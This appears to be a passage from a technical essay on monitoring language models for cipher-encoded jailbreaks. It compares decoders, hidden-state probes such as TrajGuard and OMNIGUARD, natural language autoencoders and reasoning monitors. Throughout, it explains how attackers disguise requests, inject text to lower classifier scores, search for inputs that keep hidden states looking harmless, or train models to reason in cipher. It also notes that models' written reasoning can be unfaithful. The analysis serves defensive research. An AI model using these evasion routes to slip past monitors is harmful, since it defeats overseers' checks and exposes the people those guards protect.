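Reading both sides probably helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the exchange classifier was also larger than the old reply classifier and the two systems protected different versions of Claude. Judging only by the two vulnerabilities in the new system, the difference could easily be chance, but that is less likely given that a two-stage version, which used less compute and also read both sides, had nearly the same rate (5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts).

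The exchange classifier reads everything the attacker writes, so it isn't isolated from the attacker's text. But it outputs only a score, whereas a decoder outputs text for another model to judge. An injection could still lower the score, though it couldn't make the classifier send another model an innocent sentence in place of the request.

How much a decoder loses by not reading the prompt depends on the code. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a decoder can read a Base64 reply without the prompt. It does need the prompt when the reply uses a private vocabulary. Disguising their replies also makes models less accurate. Two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the reply cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Stronger models now lose much less accuracy when they work in cipher, so the answers that a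 reply-only guard misses will probably become more useful to attackers as models improve.

One compromise, based on Anthropic's grading method, is to give the decoder the key to a code but not the rest of the prompt. In the egg example, the decoder needs only the meanings of "moon" and "sing". A glossary leaves an attacker less room for commands than a whole message does, and an ordinary program could check that it contains only pairs of words. This approach would work for simple substitutions but not for riddles or metaphors, whose meaning can depend on the whole prompt. Nobody has published a test of it as a live guard.

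## Reading the meaning from hidden states and reasoning

Any decoder has to write out the decoded request, and an attacker may be able to influence that text. But when a model answers a request written in cipher, the request's meaning must exist somewhere in the computation that produces the answer. A monitor that could find that meaning would not need the model to report anything.

The obvious place to look for the meaning is the model's hidden states, or activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The model already produces them, so reading them takes little extra compute. The theorem about low-compute filters doesn't rule out a monitor that reads hidden states, because the monitor uses the results of the model's own computation. The probe in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* read hidden states and flagged over 99% of encoded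 requests on average, though it may have learned to detect ciphertext instead of harm.

### English inside a model that writes in cipher

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, found good evidence that the meaning can be read. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter open model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places, and its answers in ordinary English. They gave it 50 questions that take several steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the state where the US president in 1905 was born.

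The researchers read the hidden states with the "logit lens", which takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the model's last step, the one that turns numbers into a choice of word. Around layer 58, the result was often the English version of the word that the model was about to write in cipher. For the question about 1905, the recovered fragments included "Roosevelt was indeed born New York City". A small language model then turned the fragments into readable paragraphs. The process used no information about which cipher the model was using.

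Fang and Marks warn that their light fine-tuning may have left most of the model's English-based processing intact, and that ROT-13 corresponds unusually neatly to English. A model that developed its own code during training might be much harder to read. They also decoded the model's own reasoning, not a message from an attacker.

In a test closer to a guard's task, *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) trained a small classifier to label prompts as harmful from the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B. The classifier used the layer where English sentences and their translations were most similar relative to unrelated sentences, and its training examples covered about half of 73 languages. Its average accuracy was 86% on the 53 natural languages and 73% on the other 20, which were ciphers such as Base64. Encoded sentences also resembled their English originals much less than ordinary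 translations did, so the shared representation the method needs is weaker for ciphers.

Even 73% may overstate how well the classifier reads ciphers. Several of the test sets, including HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that labeled all strange text as harmful would score well on them. The classifier was also fairly accurate in some languages where the model itself could barely tell positive from negative sentences.

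With a smaller model that accepts images, the classifier flagged only 0.4% of harmful requests shown as pictures of Base64 text, but at least 98% of those disguised in each of four other ways. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when the model can't interpret the input. This failure is less dangerous than a decoder's failure, because a model that can't interpret a request usually can't carry it out.

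### How TrajGuard follows a reply

A prompt's hidden states may not be enough to identify a jailbreak. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states of disguised harmful prompts often overlapped with those of harmless ones, then drifted toward the harmful group as the model wrote its reply. Their defence tracks this drift.

To prepare it, they run 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions through the target model. They record the hidden states in the eight layers most sensitive to jailbreaks, compress each state to 64 numbers, and calculate the centre and spread of each group. The system then monitors each reply as follows:

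1. For every new token, it measures how far the hidden state in each layer is from the two centres, allowing for the spread of each group. The risk score is the distance from the harmless centre minus the distance from the harmful one.
2. It smooths the scores over the last eight tokens, ignoring extreme values, and averages them across the eight layers.
3. It combines the result, *r*, with the previous running score, *p*, so that the new running score is 0.2 × *r* + 0.8 × *p*.
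4. If the running score reaches a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the reply. A judge model reads the user's message and the reply so far.
5. If the judge answers "unsafe", the reply ends. If it answers "safe", the running score returns to zero and the reply continues.

Suppose the threshold is 4 and *r* jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there. The running score goes 2, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9, 6.7, so the system pauses the reply at the fifth token. A single odd token would not trigger a pause. The real threshold is set so that 99.5% of running scores on harmless text stay below it.

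In the main tests, the judge is the target model itself, so TrajGuard still relies on that model's verdict, though only after the hidden states trigger an alarm.

### What TrajGuard achieved on ciphers

Liu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against twelve attacks, using 100 harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell from about 65% without a defence to 5%, which they report as a 95% defence rate. The defence was much weaker against ciphers. The table gives attack success rates for the cipher attack alone.

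| Target model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard | TrajGuard with a specially trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16% | 16% | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 13% | 14% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 41% | 41% | 25% | 19% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 39% | 39% | 25% | 13% | 7% |

On average, TrajGuard lowered the success rate of cipher attacks from 29% to 14%, so about half of the attacks that would have worked still did. Llama Guard 3 stopped none of them, but it and Qwen3Guard read only the prompt, while TrajGuard also had access to the reply.

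The last column helps explain the misses. Here, Liu and colleagues replaced the target model as judge with a version of Qwen3Guard they had trained on other examples of the cipher attack. With the same hidden-state monitor, average attack success fell to about 7%. So in roughly half of the remaining failures, the monitor had probably flagged the attack and the target model had rejected the flag. However, the new judge might have learned to flag ciphertext in general, and the paper gives no false positive rate for it.

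Liu and colleagues argue that the model has to decipher a request to answer it, which brings the harmful meaning into its hidden states. This is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the effect. They tested a version with no hidden-state monitor, in which the judge read the reply every 40 tokens. It had the same false positive rate as the full system but added about 750 milliseconds per reply instead of 190. They don't report how many attacks it stopped, so the comparison shows that monitoring hidden states saves time, but not that it catches anything periodic checks of the reply would miss.

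TrajGuard's false positive results are good for plain English, but none of the harmless test prompts were in cipher. On Vicuna, TrajGuard caused no refusals of 200 ordinary instructions. It raised refusals of 250 harmless but sensitive questions by 1.5 percentage points, above the 37% that Vicuna already refused by itself. Without the judge, the increase on harmless prompts was 18.4 points. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that decides from the hidden states alone, without a second model, and TrajGuard's results suggest that keeping false positives low that way may be hard.

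The paper also tests the method on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. It reports an attack success rate of 0.18% on ciphers, but the lowest possible rate above zero with 100 requests is 1%, so the figure is almost certainly 18%. It gives no undefended rate for this model. The paper suggests that a larger model can handle long and convoluted prompts for longer before its hidden states start to look harmful.

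Liu and colleagues tested no adaptive attacks. They acknowledge that someone with full access to the model and the defence could search for inputs that keep the hidden states away from the harmful region. Given how often adaptive attacks have broken other published defences, the 14% is best read as the success rate of attackers who didn't know TrajGuard was there.

### Putting internal information into words

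TrajGuard's monitor outputs a number, so a guard can't learn from it what the user asked for. A natural language autoencoder is designed to turn hidden states into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that it uses two adapted copies of the target model. One copy describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description must have preserved a lot of information.

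*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this decoder's check doesn't penalise false additions. If "The user asks how to boil an egg" and "The user asks how to boil an egg for a sick friend" lead to the same rebuilt hidden state, they get the same score. A guard relying on the decoder could then block a harmless message because of an invented detail, or pass a harmful one because of an invented excuse.

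*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the number of false claims and improved the method's results on tasks such as catching a model that had silently made something up. It also found that long training could make some of these results worse. The tasks did not involve decoding ciphers, so the method is promising but unproven for this purpose.

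SALVE, the method Hu and colleagues used to recover harmful instructions from a customer's encoded training data, scores each candidate instruction by the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives to each correct token of the encoded examples. Lower scores are better. If the model typically gives the correct tokens a probability of 0.5 under one instruction and 0.4 under a bland one, the scores are about 0.69 and 0.92, and SALVE keeps the first instruction. To fool SALVE, a model trained to call everything harmless would also have to make harmless instructions predict the harmful data well.

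In the cipher experiment, Hu and colleagues taught each model a cipher with 20,000 harmless examples, then ran the search on 317 harmful examples. In each of up to twelve rounds, the model proposed 16 possible next sentences for each of four drafts, and SALVE kept the four best results. Another model, which saw only the final text, judged whether it contained harmful instructions, mentioned a harmful topic or was generic.

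The search counted as successful if at least one of four runs gave a harmful result, so a company may have to run it several times. The control used models that didn't know the cipher, so it doesn't provide a false positive rate. To measure that, Hu and colleagues would have needed both a model that knew the cipher and harmless data written in it. This omission matters most for Gemma, because the judge counted general statements about avoiding harmful content as mentions of a harmful topic. Ordinary system instructions often contain such statements.

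A related experiment suggests how much SALVE depends on the model to propose the wording. Hu and colleagues told a model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers, then tried to recover the instruction from the numbers. SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven search methods that didn't ask the model to put what it had learned into words never named the animal.

### Written reasoning as a source of decoded text

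Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and that reasoning may already contain the decoded request. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports that models with reasoning enabled spelled out encoded requests in plain English, which helped the models refuse but did not help filters that read only the encoded text.

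A guard that read the model's reasoning would have two advantages over one that relied on a separate decoding call. The reasoning text takes no extra computation to produce, and it contains the interpretation of the input that the model wrote down while working toward its answer.

A model may not use the reasoning it writes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that models often base an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint in their reasoning, and that some go on "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer. But reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

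This is encouraging for hard ciphers, which a model may have to work through letter by letter. It is less encouraging for ciphers the model can read at a glance, because the model can answer without writing the request in English. As models get better at decoding, they will probably read more ciphers this way. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the information behind the answer passes through the written text instead of around it, and reports that training can encourage this. A company could apply the same idea by changing the decoded request in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

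Results from other tasks may not apply to decoding, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that measures of faithfulness depend on the tasks used to build them, and that improvements on one measure may not appear on another. A model whose reasoning is faithful in mathematics could leave out half of a ciphered request.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested how well a monitor can predict from the reasoning whether a model's answer to a harmful request will be safe. They compared a simple probe, which read hidden states recorded during the reasoning, with monitors that read the text. On one set of requests, the probe scored 69 out of 100 for identifying safe answers, GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 reading the text, and guessing scored 27. Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe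 on a smaller test. Students who had seen worked examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as length.

The probe led in almost every comparison, but on one of the models a text classifier beat it by 61 to 54 on another measure, which considers all possible thresholds. The models had lost some of their safety training when other researchers fine-tuned them on mathematics and science problems, so their reasoning may be unusually inconsistent with their answers.

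These results are less worrying for a guard that only needs to identify the user's request, because reasoning text is probably safer to use for that than for predicting what the model will do. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, the model reasons that a request is illegal and that it shouldn't help, then gives the instructions anyway. A monitor that relied on the stated intention would predict a refusal, but a guard that checked the reasoning for the request itself would find it in plain English and could block the answer.

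An attacker could still try to corrupt the translation. The model reads the attacker's message before it reasons, so injected instructions can affect the reasoning just as they can affect a decoder. Someone who can fine-tune the model can also train it to reason in cipher, as Fang and Marks did. The guard would then have to rely on hidden states again.

### What these methods still have to trust

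All methods that read hidden states need access to them. Verma et al. and Liu et al. describe their defences as limited to open models, but a company that runs its own closed model has the same access. The restriction matters more for businesses that build products on another company's model and for outside firms that sell guards. They may get only the final text and sometimes a version of the reasoning.

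The monitor also has to keep matching the model. TrajGuard's two centres describe how one model responds to one set of instructions, and Liu and colleagues expect them to need adjustment for specialised fields and new attacks. A customer's fine-tuning could also shift the hidden states, even if the customer did not mean to evade the monitor. Recalculating the centres for each customer's copy would help, but doing so with plain-English instructions may not reveal how that copy represents a private cipher.

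The hardest assumption to check is that nobody has trained the model to hide what it represents. Training can also do this by accident. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports an attempt to make hidden states easier to describe by training the model to bring them closer to their rebuilt versions. This removed information that a probe could previously read. A customer who wanted to hide a cipher from a probe would have more reason to keep trying.

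An attacker who can only send messages has a harder task. An instruction to describe a request as harmless may change what a decoder writes, but it doesn't directly change the score a monitor calculates from hidden states. The attacker needs a message that makes the model produce a harmful answer while its hidden states resemble those it has when giving a harmless one. With an open model, the attacker can measure the hidden states while searching for such a message. With a closed model, the attacker may learn only whether the reply stopped, so the search is slower but still possible.
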